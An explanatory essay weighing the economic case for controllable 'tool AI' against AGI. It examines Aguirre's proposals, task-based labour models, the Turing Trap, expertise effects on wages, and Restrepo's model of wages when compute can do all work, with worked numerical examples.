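# The economic case for building tool AI instead of AGI

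## The claim that tool AI could deliver most of the gains

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that is autonomous, general and at least as capable as human experts, so that it could do a person's whole job. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI all set out to build it. The economic argument for building it is that machines able to do any job might produce far more than people can, and might find cures and inventions that would take people decades. The best-known objections to AGI concern safety, but some opponents also claim that "tool AI" could supply most of the same economic gains and leave people with work worth paying for.

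Tool AI is AI that people direct and can control. It may be very capable or fairly general, but it does not combine high autonomy, generality and capability. An autonomous agent is an AI system that plans and carries out a multi-step task without a person approving each step. Any AGI would be an autonomous agent, but an agent can fall well short of AGI. For example, a program may plan and act alone to rebook cancelled flights but be unable to do anything else.

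### Aguirre's argument

Anthony Aguirre is a physicist who runs the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI. In *Keep the Future Human* (2025), he describes AGI as the combination of autonomy (acting independently), generality (breadth of scope and adaptability) and intelligence, or capability (competence at cognitive tasks). Full AGI has all three at or above the level of the best humans. Aguirre thinks this combination explains why people are so much more effective than current software, and why a machine that had it could replace them entirely. If a system lacks one of the three, a person has to supply it.

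Tool AI includes any system that does not combine high autonomy, generality and capability, so the term covers much more than calculators and chess programs. In *Engineering the future*, the essay's ninth chapter, Aguirre gives examples with one property each: a bot that bids in auctions is autonomous, a small language model is general, and AlphaGo, the program that beat the world's best Go players, is capable. Systems with two of the properties have more uses and carry more risk, and he would allow them under heavy management. He would also allow developers to combine AI components with ordinary software, in such a way that people can follow how the parts work together. No component would come close to AGI, though the whole might be "both highly general and highly capable".

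Such systems remain tools only while people control them, and Aguirre sets two requirements for that control. People must stay "deeply and centrally involved" in what the system does, without handing it the key decisions. When a system acts alone, its makers must guarantee limits on its actions. The guarantee must give the probability of a failure and a reason to believe that figure, as engineers in other safety-critical fields have to do. He hopes that mathematical proof will eventually provide some of these guarantees, for instance that a person can always shut a program down. When he wrote, such proofs were feasible for short programs and simple properties.

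Aguirre claims that, economically, "we may lose surprisingly little" without AGI. He argues that people had barely begun to explore the uses of existing systems in 2025. He adds that some of the most capable AI is narrow, such as the programs that recognise speech or make scientific predictions, and falls well within the limits on computation that he would impose. He also expects that giving powerful tools to the world's existing experts, such as nuclear physicists, biologists and chemists, will speed up progress without "a server farm full of a million digital geniuses".

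These points suggest that tools are worth a great deal, but they do not show that AGI would add little more. Whether the difference is "surprisingly little" depends on the gains with AGI and the gains without it, and Aguirre estimates neither. The remark about physicists also assumes that science is held back by a lack of good tools. If it is held back by a lack of skilled labor, a million digital physicists would provide that labor. Aguirre's fallback argument is that humanity can wait and build AGI once it is safe, but that argument is about timing and would need defending even if the loss were small.

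He concedes that it will take longer to reach "immortality and the cure to all diseases" without AGI, and calls this "a real cost". He weighs this against the chance that instability caused by AI ends in global conflict or the collapse of society, which would make the best health innovations useless. This argument will do little to persuade readers who think that chance is small.

Aguirre concedes more on jobs. He writes that stopping short of AGI would mean AI agents take over far fewer jobs entirely, but that "huge labor displacement is still probable over a period of years". He reasons from history. When a task is automated, its products become cheaper and some of the people who used to do it stay on, generally with more skill and better pay, while the labour of others becomes worth little or nothing. Meanwhile, some services become more expensive because wages in them rise without a matching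 gain in efficiency (economists call this cost disease). Aguirre finds it "deeply unclear" whether the people whose labour loses value come out ahead, so he pairs the argument with proposals for sharing income. The chapter is a better guide to his claim than the essay's *Executive summary*, where he writes more optimistically that well-governed tool AI can make "human experts and institutions more effective rather than replacing them".

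Aguirre returned to the subject in 2026 with an essay series, *A Better Path for AI*. He discussed it on a podcast episode that the Future of Life Institute released on 11 May, *Why We Should Build AI Tools, Not AI Replacements*, which covers races for attention, attachment, automation and superintelligence. Treating automation as a separate race matters for the economic argument because firms can replace many workers with systems well short of AGI, so a ban on AGI would not stop that race. The proposed remedy also goes beyond such a ban. A launch text on the blog of a supporter, Donline (2026), promises a framework that "creates market incentives for controllable tools over autonomous agents", and describes tool AI as "economically competitive". These two claims are in tension, because if tools could already match agents on cost and quality, firms would need little encouragement to buy them.

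Max Tegmark, the physicist who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, also argues that controllable tools built for specific goals can deliver nearly everything people hope for from AI, so there is no need to build systems that nobody knows how to control. The institute itself stresses OpenAI's definition of AGI, "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work", as a sign that developers want to replace people.

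### Complements, substitutes and two measures of the economy

A technology complements labour if having more of it raises the value of an hour of human work, and substitutes for labour if having more of it lowers that value. A pneumatic nail gun is a complement. The labour economist David Autor (2024) observes that it is an indispensable time-saver for a roofer but mostly a hazard for a home hobbyist, so it makes knowing how to roof more worthwhile. The automatic telephone exchange was a substitute. Conversable Economist's *Can AI Tools Be Pro-Worker?* (2026) uses switchboard operators as the example of workers whom a technology replaced outright. Once a machine could connect the calls, an hour of an operator's time was worth very little to the telephone company.

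A tool that speeds up work does not necessarily make an hour of that work worth more. If nail guns double the speed of roofing but demand for roofs doesn't grow, some roofers will have to find other work. Whether a tool complements workers therefore depends on the market as well as on the tool's design.

The labour share is the fraction of national income that people earn from work rather than from owning capital, such as machines, buildings and software. It can fall while workers get richer. If a country's income doubles from 100 to 200 and the labour share drops from 60 to 40 per cent, workers' income still rises from 60 to 80.

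Total factor productivity is output per combined unit of labour and capital. Growth models usually write it as the A in

Y = A × F(K, L)

where Y is output, K is capital, L is labour, and F is the rule by which capital and labour turn into output. A bakery that gets 10 per cent more bread from the same ovens and the same bakers' hours has raised its A by 10 per cent. Economists use A as the standard measure of technology. A higher A means that there is more to go round, and leaves open who gets it. In principle AI could raise A enormously while the labour share heads towards zero.

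### The four premises

In these terms the economic case for tool AI comes apart into four premises.

1. Tool AI would yield most of the economic and scientific gains that AGI would yield.
2. Tool AI complements workers.
3. AGI substitutes for workers.
4. Markets will not choose tools over AGI unaided, but policy can bring that choice about.

Economists can test Premise 1, that tool AI could deliver most of the gains, by modeling the same economy with assistive tools and then with autonomous agents. They can also examine the record of AI in science and medicine where people stayed in charge. The answer depends mainly on which tasks are bottlenecks, meaning the tasks that limit total output however much there is of everything else. For example, if the slow step in bringing a drug to patients is a clinical trial that takes years no matter who designed the molecule, AGI adds little to what a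 chemist with good tools can do. AGI could add a great deal if the slow step is the thinking.

Experiments that give people AI, and data on wages and employment, can test whether tools complement workers. There is already reason for caution. *Building pro-worker artificial intelligence* (Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson, 2026) sorts technological change into five kinds and finds only one, the creation of new tasks, unambiguously good for workers. The Atlantic's *A Better Way to Think About AI* (2025) describes an MIT study in which radiologists became less accurate when they used an AI diagnostic tool, although the tool alone outperformed two-thirds of radiologists. Read strictly, premise 2 is also incompatible with Aguirre's forecast of large displacement. He can still defend the comparative claim that human work would keep more of its value in a world of tools than in a world of AGI.

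The definition of AGI can't establish premise 3. AGI is AI that could do a person's whole job, but it is a substitute in the economic sense only if it lowers the value of human work. TIME's *What Happens When AI Replaces Workers?* comes close to treating the premise as true by definition when it warns that capital "might fully substitute for labor" for the first time in history. AI Frontiers' *How AI Could Benefit Workers, Even If It Displaces Most Jobs* (2026) argues that falling prices and bottlenecks could make automation good for workers, provided that the machines vastly outperform them. Roughly, if machines make most things very cheap and people still do something that the economy needs, a human wage buys more. The harder case is one in which machines can do all the necessary work, and models of wages under those conditions bear directly on this premise.

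Premise 4 makes predictions about both firms and governments. Aguirre distrusts the market because a company that automates away labour costs could capture a significant part of the world's $100 trillion annual output. Mechanize, a company that aims at "the full automation of the economy", agrees about the incentive but calls the choice between tools and agents a "false choice", because it believes somebody will inevitably build agents that fully replace human labour. Luke Drago, co-founder of Workshop Labs, quotes this passage to dispute it, arguing that societies can steer which technologies come first.

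Profit may not be the only thing that pushes developers towards automation. In *Steering AI Beyond Automation*, Unger and Narayanan partly blame the intellectual culture of computer science. They also report that a small but growing number of businesses are turning to collaboration between people and AI after disappointing attempts at automation, which suggests that markets might partly correct the problem on their own. *AI Evaluation Should Work With Humans* (2026) adds that researchers measure AI mostly by how well it does tasks in place of people, and developers improve what researchers measure. Erik Brynjolfsson, an economist at Stanford, has named the pull towards imitating humans the "Turing Trap". Settling premise 4 would require evidence about how firms behave under competition, and about whether taxes, liability rules and public funding have changed the direction of a technology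 before.

The first two premises are also in tension, because a broader definition of tool AI makes it easier to believe that tools would yield most of the gains but harder to believe that they would leave workers' value intact. For example, one manager directing a composite system that is "both highly general and highly capable" might do the work of a whole department. The system would still count as a tool because the manager controls it, but the rest of the department would no longer be needed. An argument that relies on such a system to support premise 1 and on a nail gun to support premise 2 uses "tool" in two different senses.

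### Three distinctions that the debate merges

Writers on AI tend to confuse three separate distinctions. Whether a system is a tool or an agent depends on who chooses the steps. Whether it is narrow or general depends on the range of tasks it can do. Automation and augmentation are effects on work. In automation, a machine performs a task that a person performed before, while augmentation makes a person more productive at a task or able to do a new one. The same system can do either, depending on who uses it and for what.

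*The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) shows how easily the three can be conflated. It defines tool AI as "specialised systems that humans use to solve specific problems" and contrasts it with "agentic AI", autonomous systems that make decisions on people's behalf. It then claims that this distinction determines whether AI "extends human agency or replaces it". On that account, tools are narrow and augment people by definition, so premise 2 needs no evidence.

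Narrow tools can eliminate jobs, as the automatic telephone exchange shows. It only connects calls, it makes no plans, and a person directs it by dialling a number. Nobody would call it an agent, but it eliminated the operator's job while making life easier for the caller. Talk of "human control" can therefore mislead, because the person who controls a tool is often not the person whose work it takes over.

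An autonomous agent can also assist a worker. The editor who writes Conversable Economist recalls that he used to walk into the library stacks to find the articles a manuscript cited. The internet let him look them up from his desk, so he now checks many more. An agent could read the reference list, search several archives, retry dead links and deliver a folder of articles without asking him to approve each step. The editor would still judge whether the articles supported the manuscript, and could check more manuscripts in a week. Unger and Narayanan want researchers to design agents for this kind of collaboration, which they say raises technical problems that work on full automation tends to ignore. A rule that favoured tools over agents would burden the editor's assistant but not the automatic telephone exchange, which replaced human operators.

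## When a technology makes human work more valuable

Premise 2, that tools complement workers, needs more support than the label "tool" provides. Labour economists mostly study whether a technology complements workers by dividing jobs into tasks and working out what happens to the tasks that people keep.

### The task model

Much later work builds on the version of this approach that Acemoglu and Restrepo set out in *Automation and New Tasks* (2019). A job is a bundle of tasks, and a firm decides task by task whether to use people or machines. *New Insights on Past and Present Impacts of Automation*, a plain summary from the National Bureau of Economic Research, gives the example of a shirt company that can choose people, machines with human operators, software or robots for design, knitting, processing, accounting and sales. In the formal model, which *Occupational Tasks, Automation, and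 Economic Growth* (2025) restates, people and machines differ in productivity at each task, and each task goes to whichever is more efficient for the firm.

*Organizing Intelligence* (2026) stresses that people can stay employed even if AI is more productive at every task, because firms compare relative prices. If an AI system does twice as much work per hour as a clerk but costs three times as much, the firm keeps the clerk.

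When a machine takes over a task, the people who used to do it crowd into the tasks that remain, which pushes wages down (the displacement effect). Production also becomes cheaper, so firms sell more and need more of the work that people still do, which pushes wages up (the productivity effect). Technology can also create new tasks at which people have the advantage. Acemoglu and Restrepo call this the reinstatement effect, because it brings labour back into production.

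A small example shows how the two effects of automation compete. Imagine an economy with 100 workers and ten tasks, in which each task always earns a tenth of total income. Output is worth $10,000 a day. People do eight of the tasks, so they earn 80 per cent of the income, or $80 each. The wage is

wage = labour share × output ÷ number of workers

Now a machine takes over one of the eight tasks, and everybody finds work in the other seven. The labour share drops to 70 per cent. If the machine is good enough to raise output to $12,500, workers earn $8,750 between them and the wage rises to $87.50. If it is barely cheaper than the people it replaced and output rises only to $10,500, the wage falls to $73.50. The wage rises only if output exceeds about $11,430, a gain of 14.3 per cent.

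The labour share falls by the same amount in both cases, so the gain in output decides whether the wage rises. That gain depends on how much cheaper the machine is than the workers it replaced. Acemoglu and Restrepo therefore argue that machines just good enough to replace people are a greater threat to workers than "brilliant" ones, because they displace people without making the economy much richer. Even in the bad case, wages can rise if people gain a new task in place of one that machines do. If the labour share then returns to 80 per cent, an output of $10,500 pays each worker $84.

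The example holds the division of income among tasks fixed. In richer models, the outcome also depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input can replace another. In *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* (2026), wages fall if AI is a perfect substitute for labour. In the model's baseline, where AI and labour complement each other, wages rise even though income shifts towards the owners of capital. In *Data-Driven Automation* (2026), by contrast, easy substitution between tasks helps workers. If tasks can readily replace each other, automation may stop while humans still do some tasks, and wages keep growing. If tasks strongly complement each other, the displacement and productivity effects cancel exactly in the long run and wages stagnate.

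History gives some reason for optimism about new tasks. Automation alone should have steadily reduced the labour share since the Industrial Revolution. Acemoglu and colleagues point out that it rose in the United States during the first eight decades of the twentieth century, and that rich countries have higher labour shares than poor ones despite automating more. They attribute this mainly to the creation of new expert tasks. More than six in ten American workers in 2018 worked in occupational specialties that did not exist in 1940.

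The later record is worse. Labour's share of value added in American manufacturing fell from 74 to 46 per cent between 1981 and 2016. Acemoglu and Restrepo attribute the slower growth of employment over the three decades before their 2019 study to faster displacement of workers by automation, especially in manufacturing, slower creation of new tasks for workers, and slower productivity growth. The new tasks also went to different people. After 1980 automation removed mostly production, clerical and administrative work, while much of the new work was professional, technical or managerial and often required a degree, so a machinist who lost his job gained little from it.

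### The Turing Trap

Alan Turing proposed in 1950 that a machine should count as intelligent if people could not tell its answers from a human's. In *The Turing Trap*, Brynjolfsson (2022) argues that the field has tried to imitate people ever since, and that this goal limits the economic gains from AI. He imagines that Daedalus, the mythical Greek inventor, had built machines 3,500 years ago that did every job Greeks did then. They would have had plenty of leisure, clay pots and horse-drawn carts, but their medicine would still have been incense and chanting, now automated. Their living standards would have been far below ours, because most of the value created since then comes from goods and services that did not exist then. Similarly, Brynjolfsson notes that robot cashiers in a bookshop would have saved Jeff Bezos a little money, whereas Amazon changed how people find and buy books.

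The Greek example is a good argument against machines that copy a fixed list of jobs, but a much weaker one against AGI. Daedalus was an inventor, and machines that could also do his job could have gone on to invent vaccines and jet engines. Anyone who uses the example to argue that little would be lost without AGI has to explain why machines as capable as human experts would do only the tasks people already do.

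Brynjolfsson's argument about power is stronger. Much of the knowledge a business runs on is in its employees' heads, where the employer cannot own it. An employer who needs that knowledge has to pay for it and has some reason to listen to the people who hold it. Once the knowledge is in software, the firm can own it, copy it and concentrate it. A government could still share out the proceeds of a fully automated economy, but people no longer needed for production would be badly placed to resist if those in control later cut their share, because without economic power they would also lack the political power to get it back.

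This worry applies to some tools as well as to AGI. Acemoglu and colleagues describe Schneider Electric's electrician's assistant as pro-worker. It helps engineers and technicians find faults in machinery. The company trained it on documents that highly educated engineers had written while diagnosing faults and recommending repairs. Engineers using it reportedly finish maintenance reports in half the time, but some of their knowledge is now in a system that Schneider owns.

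Brynjolfsson blames researchers, managers and governments for favouring automation even when augmentation would create more value. Researchers find human abilities convenient targets because people have already shown that the tasks are possible. Managers can swap a machine into an existing process and measure the savings, while building a new product around people and machines means reorganising the business. The tax system also favours automation. If two firms each make a billion dollars of profit, but one employs a thousand people and the other employs none, the second generates far less tax. In 2021 the top federal rate in the United States was 37 per cent on labour income and 20 per cent on long-term capital gains.

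Convenience and lower taxes may explain why firms automate, but the claim that automation is *over*-rewarded also requires some harm that firms don't bear. Brynjolfsson points to the damage that job losses do to families and communities. He also notes that companies underinvest in training because trained workers can leave for a competitor. These are plausible market failures, though he does not estimate how much they push firms toward automation. He wants new benchmarks for AI and better incentives but opposes slowing the technology down, so he agrees at most partly with those who would stop short of AGI.

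### One worker's substitute, another's complement

Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2023), in *The Turing Transformation*, accept that AI researchers copy human skills but dispute that this is bad for workers in general. If the skill is scarce and well paid, automating it can open a good job to many people who lack it. They adapt a model of Acemoglu's in which a firm needs equal amounts of two tasks and output is the smaller of the two:

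Y = min(y₁, y₂)

Suppose the first task is diagnosing patients and the second is caring for them. Only specialists can diagnose well, but anyone can provide care. To illustrate the model with simple numbers, assume everyone works two hours. A specialist spends an hour on each task, produces one unit of output and earns up to 1. Other workers earn 0.8 in two hours elsewhere. If AI takes over diagnosis, any worker can spend both hours on care, which would allow two units of output. Splitting the job between worker and machine loses a fifth of that, leaving 1.6, and the AI costs another 0.64. That leaves 0.96 per worker, which firms will pay as wages if they compete for workers.

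With two other workers for every specialist, the specialist loses 0.04 and each of the others gains 0.16. The three workers' total pay rises from 2.6 to 2.88 and is shared more equally. Agrawal and colleagues call this a Turing Transformation. The effect depends on the mix of workers. If everybody is a specialist, the same AI at the same price lowers pay from 1 to 0.96. Firms would then have no reason to adopt it, but they could use the threat of adopting it to bargain wages down.

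London taxi drivers are the best-known real case. Most studied for three or four years to memorise the city's streets, until phone maps gave everybody the same ability. Drivers' wages fell, but far more people could drive for a living. The United States had about 200,000 professional taxi and limousine drivers in 2018, and Agrawal and colleagues write that more than ten times as many now drive for Uber alone.

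Acemoglu and colleagues do not classify ride-hailing as pro-worker, because it made taxi drivers' work less valuable. They also acknowledge that the new drivers vastly outnumber the taxi drivers. The two groups of economists agree on most of the facts but differ over how much weight to give the taxi drivers who lost a good living relative to the new drivers who gained a modest one.

Augmentation can increase inequality too, because the same technology can complement some workers and replace others. Agrawal and colleagues argue that computers and the internet are augmenting technologies by the usual test, since they did things no person could do. But they helped educated workers most. Computers also took over routine bookkeeping and clerical work, which helped to hollow out the middle of the wage distribution.

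Their optimism depends on two assumptions. The first is that firms have to compete for workers, and the paper concedes that owners of AI with enough market power might keep the gains. The other is that the AI can't do the second task. If a machine can both diagnose patients and look after them, opening the job to more people is not worth much. The model therefore gives some support to narrow tools over AGI, though Brynjolfsson's followers might not like that the tool helps most workers by automating what an expert does.

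### When losing a task raises pay

Workers earn more from a skill if employers need it and few people have it. Acemoglu and colleagues compare school crossing guards, who earn around $40,000 a year in the United States, with air traffic controllers, who earn about $145,000. Both prevent collisions, but almost any adult can learn to be a crossing guard in a few days, while a controller needs years of training.

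*Expertise* (Autor and Thompson, 2025) uses this idea to explain why automation raises pay in some occupations and lowers it in others. It assumes that an expert can do all the tasks of a less expert worker but not the reverse, and that each worker must do all of the occupation's tasks that aren't automated. If a machine takes over the easy tasks, workers spend more time on the hard ones. Pay rises, but fewer people qualify. If a machine takes over the hard tasks, more people qualify, and the competition lowers pay.

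Two kinds of clerk show the difference. Computers took over much of the routine work of both accounting clerks and stock and inventory clerks. The accounting clerks were left with problems that required specialised knowledge. The inventory clerks were left mostly with counting, stocking and weighing. Autor and Thompson estimate what happened to each group in the United States between 1980 and 2018, with wages adjusted for inflation:

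| Occupation | Employment, 1980 | Employment, 2018 | Hourly wage, 1980 | Hourly wage, 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accounting clerks | 1.62 million | 1.11 million | $13.07 | $18.17 |
| Stock and inventory clerks | 0.54 million | 1.48 million | $14.30 | $12.43 |

The pattern extends beyond clerks. Autor and Thompson compared official descriptions of tasks from 1977 and 2018 across 303 occupations, and scored the expertise in each task by how rare and specialised its vocabulary was. Occupations that lost inexpert tasks tended to rise in relative pay and fall in employment, while those that lost expert tasks tended to fall in relative pay and rise in employment. Separately, occupations that gained tasks grew and those that lost tasks shrank, whatever the level of expertise.

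Other explanations could account for part of this. Autor and Thompson acknowledge that the number of accounting clerks may have fallen because clerks became so productive that employers needed fewer of them, rather than because few people qualified. Effects also vary within an occupation. Freund and Mann (2025), in *Job Transformation, Specialization, and the Labor Market Effects of AI*, apply a similar approach to language models. They find that in office jobs highly exposed to automation, workers who specialise in processing information leave and lose pay, while those better at dealing with customers and coordinating colleagues stay and gain.

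Raising workers' pay and opening jobs to more workers can be conflicting goals for tool AI. An AI legal assistant that finds precedents may make a good barrister more valuable. One that supplies the barrister's judgment may benefit paralegals by letting them do the barrister's work. People would direct the system in both cases.

### Pro-worker AI

Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson define pro-worker technologies as those that "make human skills and expertise more valuable by expanding worker capabilities". This is a demanding test. They sort technologies as follows, mostly with examples from an electrician's work:

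| Type of technology | Example | Value of human expertise | Labour share | Pro-worker? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labour-augmenting | Electric cable stripper | Up or down | About the same | Ambiguous |
| Capital-augmenting | Lighter, faster cable stripper | Up or down | About the same | Ambiguous |
| Automating | Cable-installing robot | Down | Down | No |
| Expertise-levelling | Blood oximeter | Up for entrants, perhaps down for incumbents | Up or down | Ambiguous |
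| Task-creating | Fibre optics, ethernet | Up | Up | Yes |

The cable stripper, like Autor's nail gun, speeds up work without guaranteeing better pay, so its effect on the value of that work is rated "ambiguous". Fibre optics counts as making electricians' work more valuable because it gave them something new and difficult to install.

Three imaginary tools for aircraft mechanics illustrate the distinctions. The first gives instructions so complete that "any kid with a screwdriver" can service a plane. The second helps a trained mechanic diagnose harder faults, and the third trains mechanics to maintain spacecraft. All three are narrow and leave the repairs to a human, but the first makes a mechanic's training worthless, and the second may expose experienced mechanics to competition from novices. Only the third is clearly pro-worker, since there are hardly any spacecraft mechanics to undercut.

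Joshua Gans, who co-wrote *The Turing Transformation*, thinks the definition contradicts itself. In *wtf is pro worker ai*, he argues that expertise is valuable because it is scarce, while expanding what workers can do makes it less scarce. Education also makes expertise less scarce. Universal schooling removed the premium people once earned for being able to read, and nobody calls schools anti-worker. He adds that it is hard to predict which category a technology will fall into, so economists should look for something the market fails to price.

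Gans is right that the term "pro-worker" obscures a choice between workers. New tasks avoid the contradiction only for a while, because the workers who take them up eventually become incumbents themselves. Acemoglu and colleagues admit this about their example of spacecraft mechanics but say that it worries them less. Gans's objection does not undermine the whole classification, because an economy that keeps producing new expert tasks can raise the value of labour as a whole even as each skill loses its scarcity. MIT Stone Center's *What makes new work different from more work?* summarises evidence that workers in new kinds of work earn a premium because few others have the expertise.

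### Does the case for collaboration survive better AI?

Even if AI can act like an expert, Acemoglu and colleagues argue for keeping the human expert, because automation needs far more reliability than collaboration does. Nobody would accept a spreadsheet that invents numbers or a robotic surgeon that breaks down during a bypass, but a stethoscope only has to help a doctor do better than she would without it. Modern AI improvises instead of following fixed rules, which makes it less trustworthy on its own and more useful as an adviser.

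David Autor and James Manyika, who works at Google, made this argument earlier, in their essay for The Atlantic. They compared imperfect automation to jumping halfway across a canyon. They explained that doctors in the MIT radiology study could not tell when to trust the AI tool. The doctors often overrode its confident predictions and deferred to its uncertain ones when their own judgments were better. The tool's makers had designed it to read scans like a radiologist rather than to work with radiologists.

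Their other main example is Air France Flight 447. In 2009 ice blocked the plane's airspeed sensors and the autopilot switched off, leaving the crew to fly by hand. The pilots, startled and out of practice, stalled a plane that was still flyable. Autor and Manyika prefer the heads-up display, which projects flight data into the pilot's line of sight and leaves the pilot in control. Airlines have found that landings with these displays result in fewer tail strikes and burst tyres than automatic landings.

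These cases support the argument at a given level of reliability. A calculation shows what happens as reliability improves. Suppose a person does a task for $50, an AI agent does it for $1, and each uncorrected mistake costs $1,000. A reviewer charges $15 to check the agent's work and catches nine mistakes in ten. For simplicity, assume the person working alone makes no mistakes.

| Agent's failure rate | Person alone | Agent with reviewer | Agent alone |
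|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | $50 | $21 | $51 |
| 1% | $50 | $17 | $11 |

At a failure rate of 5 per cent, collaboration is much cheaper. Below about 1.7 per cent, the reviewer costs more than the mistakes she prevents, so a firm that cares only about cost will drop her even though the agent still makes mistakes. If a mistake costs $100,000 instead, the threshold falls to about 0.017 per cent, so human review should last much longer in surgery than in processing invoices.

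The Air France case suggests a further difficulty, which is that people lose attention and skill as a machine becomes more reliable. If the reviewer in the example catches only half of the mistakes, the firm does better without her once the agent's failure rate falls below 3 per cent, rather than 1.7 per cent. A design like the heads-up display may keep her skills fresh, but only if she still does a good part of the work, which reduces the firm's savings.

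Firms also accept automation that isn't flawless. Autor and Manyika mention self-checkout lines and computerised airline phone agents, which don't always perform better than people. Customers put up with the inconvenience, so the company has less reason to pay for a human. People make mistakes too, so an AI agent only has to do better than the available worker.

The economists who make the reliability argument don't claim it will always hold. Acemoglu and colleagues write that the core tasks of teachers, health workers and craft workers are ill-suited to full automation "at least at present", and they expect driverless taxis to hurt ride-hailing drivers. Autor and Manyika predicted in August 2025 that AI would not be ready to cross the canyon for most of the next decade, but they allowed that AI may come to diagnose patients better on its own. Their case for collaboration is therefore good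 advice while AI systems still make serious mistakes, which developers are working to eliminate, but it gives no lasting economic reason to keep people involved.

The argument also doesn't show that people will be paid more. In the example, they earn $50 per task before the agent arrives and $15 afterwards. Unless demand grows a great deal or reviewing requires scarcer skills, total pay for this work falls even though the human is still indispensable.

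### What becomes of the second premise

Tools do not always complement workers. The imaginary mechanic's guide and the phone map each lower the value of somebody's work. Defenders of tool AI would have to show that the tools they favour raise output enough, that these tools either leave people scarce skills to use or create new expert tasks, and that enough workers can move into those tasks.

The argument for tool AI is stronger when the alternative is AGI. A narrow tool leaves some tasks to people, including some of the new ones that appear. AGI could learn the new tasks too, so they might no longer restore labour's share of income as they did in the past. Tool AI's advantage shrinks as it becomes more general, because it could then take on more of the new tasks. If machines could do every task, how far wages would fall would depend on how scarce the machines were.

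## Wages and output when machines can do all necessary work

A firm has no reason to pay a person more than it would pay for a machine that does the same work equally well. AGI could do any job, so the cost of running it would put a ceiling on wages. Pascual Restrepo, an economist at Yale and a member of Anthropic's Economic Advisory Council since 2025, concludes in *We Won't be Missed* (2025) that under this ceiling labour's share of income across the economy would shrink towards zero, yet average wages could be higher than before AGI.

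### How compute comes to set the wage

In the model, people and computers can both supply any type of work:

X = L + Q / α

X is the amount of work, L is the human labour that goes into it, Q is the compute that firms assign to it, and α is the compute it takes to match one unit of human labour. AGI means that α is finite for every type of work, though it may still be too large for a machine to be worth using. Restrepo includes physical work because he assumes that computers can control the necessary machinery, and therapy because he thinks enough compute could make up for the missing "human touch". He also assumes that the supply of compute keeps growing without limit.

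He then divides work into two types. Bottleneck work must expand for the economy to keep growing, and if it doesn't, its price rises without limit. Likely examples are producing energy, feeding people and advancing science. Supplementary work can stay fixed while the economy grows, and its price stays within bounds. He suggests hospitality, crafts, literature, customer support and perhaps academic economics as examples.

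Machines eventually take over all the bottleneck work. If they did only half of it and people did the rest, compute would keep growing but the number of people would not, so machine output would grow while human output stayed the same. An additional hour of the human work would become more valuable until it was worth more than the compute that could replace it. Firms would then use compute for that work too. Supplementary work may stay with people because its value never exceeds that of the compute needed to replace it.

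This changes how people and machines combine. While each does necessary work that the other doesn't, more compute makes human work more valuable. Once compute can expand all the bottleneck work by itself, a person's contribution is only the compute that she saves. Output becomes a sum:

Y = P × (Q + sum of c × H over the skills that compete with machines) + N

Q is now the economy's total compute and P is the output that one more unit of it yields. H is the number of people with a given skill, and c is the compute it takes to match one of them at the task where machines need the most. N is the contribution of people whose best use is supplementary work that machines leave alone, and it has an upper limit. Everybody else earns

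wage = P × c

Since P settles at a constant and c is fixed, total wages stop growing while output grows with compute, so labour's share of output tends to zero.

In a small example economy, there are 100 workers and two kinds of necessary work, calculation and repair, and any worker can do either. Daily output in dollars is 100 times the square root of (calculation × repair), with each measured in days of human work. A machine needs one unit of compute to do a worker's day of calculation and four units to do a worker's day of repair.

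| Units of compute | Daily output | Price of a unit | Cost of a day's repair by machine | Daily wage | Labour share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $5,000 | – | – | $50 | 100% |
| 100 | $10,000 | $50 | $200 | $50 | 50% |
| 400 | $20,000 | $25 | $100 | $100 | 50% |
| 1,600 | $50,000 | $25 | $100 | $100 | 20% |
| 9,600 | $250,000 | $25 | $100 | $100 | 4% |

With 100 units of compute, machines do all the calculation and people do all the repairs. Adding compute makes repairs more valuable, so the wage rises. It also lowers the price of compute, and at 400 units the wage and the cost of having a machine do a repair are both $100. Beyond that, machines do some of the repairs too, and the wage stops rising. The price of compute stops falling because machines can now expand both kinds of work together.

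The labour share could take a long time to vanish. Restrepo cites estimates of 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁸ operations per second for a human brain, and a 2023 estimate of about 10²¹ for all the world's computers. On those figures, the computers had the processing power of between 1,000 and 100,000 people. He also cites a long-run limit of 10⁵⁴, and the combined computing power of eight billion brains would be negligible by comparison. Raw operations are a crude guide, since an AI system may need far more or far less compute than a brain for the same task.

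### Why average wages could be higher after AGI

In the example, the wage is $50 without machines and doubles to $100 with AGI. People gain because they can leave calculation to the machines and specialise in repair, where they save the most compute.

Restrepo proves a more general version. Imagine moving a small, representative group of workers to a zone without AGI, where they would produce things in the old way and earn the old wages. In competitive markets, no such move can raise total output, so these workers must already add at least as much in the AGI economy. Since workers earn what they add, their total wages can't be lower than before AGI, though people with some skills may still lose.

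He also extends the model to let AGI do scientific research. Technology then improves as compute grows, and his equations imply that production workers' wages keep rising with technology. Their share of income still approaches zero, because output grows with both technology and compute.

Some work may never be automated. If compute is more useful for fusion research than for running hotels, hotel staff keep their jobs. Lichtenberg (2026), in *A Yale economist says AGI won’t automate most jobs*, presents this as a prediction, but in the model it is only a possibility. Those jobs might not be good ones. Firms would leave them to people because workers were so plentiful that wages were too low to justify using compute.

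### What the result leaves out

The proof uses an economy with no compute as its baseline, whereas today's economy is already partly automated. In *Discussion*, their published response to the chapter, Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025) object that moving from partial to full automation might not benefit workers. They cite Autor and Thompson's finding that wages fall when machines take over workers' most expert tasks.

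Suppose the 100-worker economy has 1,600 units of compute but no machine can do repairs. Compute does all the calculation, output is $40,000 a day, and workers earn $200 each because repairs are scarce. If somebody then invents a machine that can do repairs, output rises to $50,000 but the wage halves to $100. Workers are still better off than they were without machines.

Restrepo finds the same drop in his account of the transition. If compute is the constraint, machines take over each task only once the wage has risen to match their cost, and total wages rise throughout. If inventing the algorithms is the constraint, compute is already plentiful when a new capability arrives, so firms adopt it at once. Workers whose last remaining task can now be automated then lose the premium they earned by being scarce. A society that stopped at tool AI would be trying to preserve that premium.

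The proof also assumes that compute and human skill are the only scarce inputs. People in the zone without AGI would need land to grow food, and data centres and power plants might need the same land. Restrepo acknowledges this, but replies that AGI would help to expand the supply of land and energy, and that the total of wages and rents would still rise. A worker who owns no land would receive none of the rents, however, and could still be worse off.

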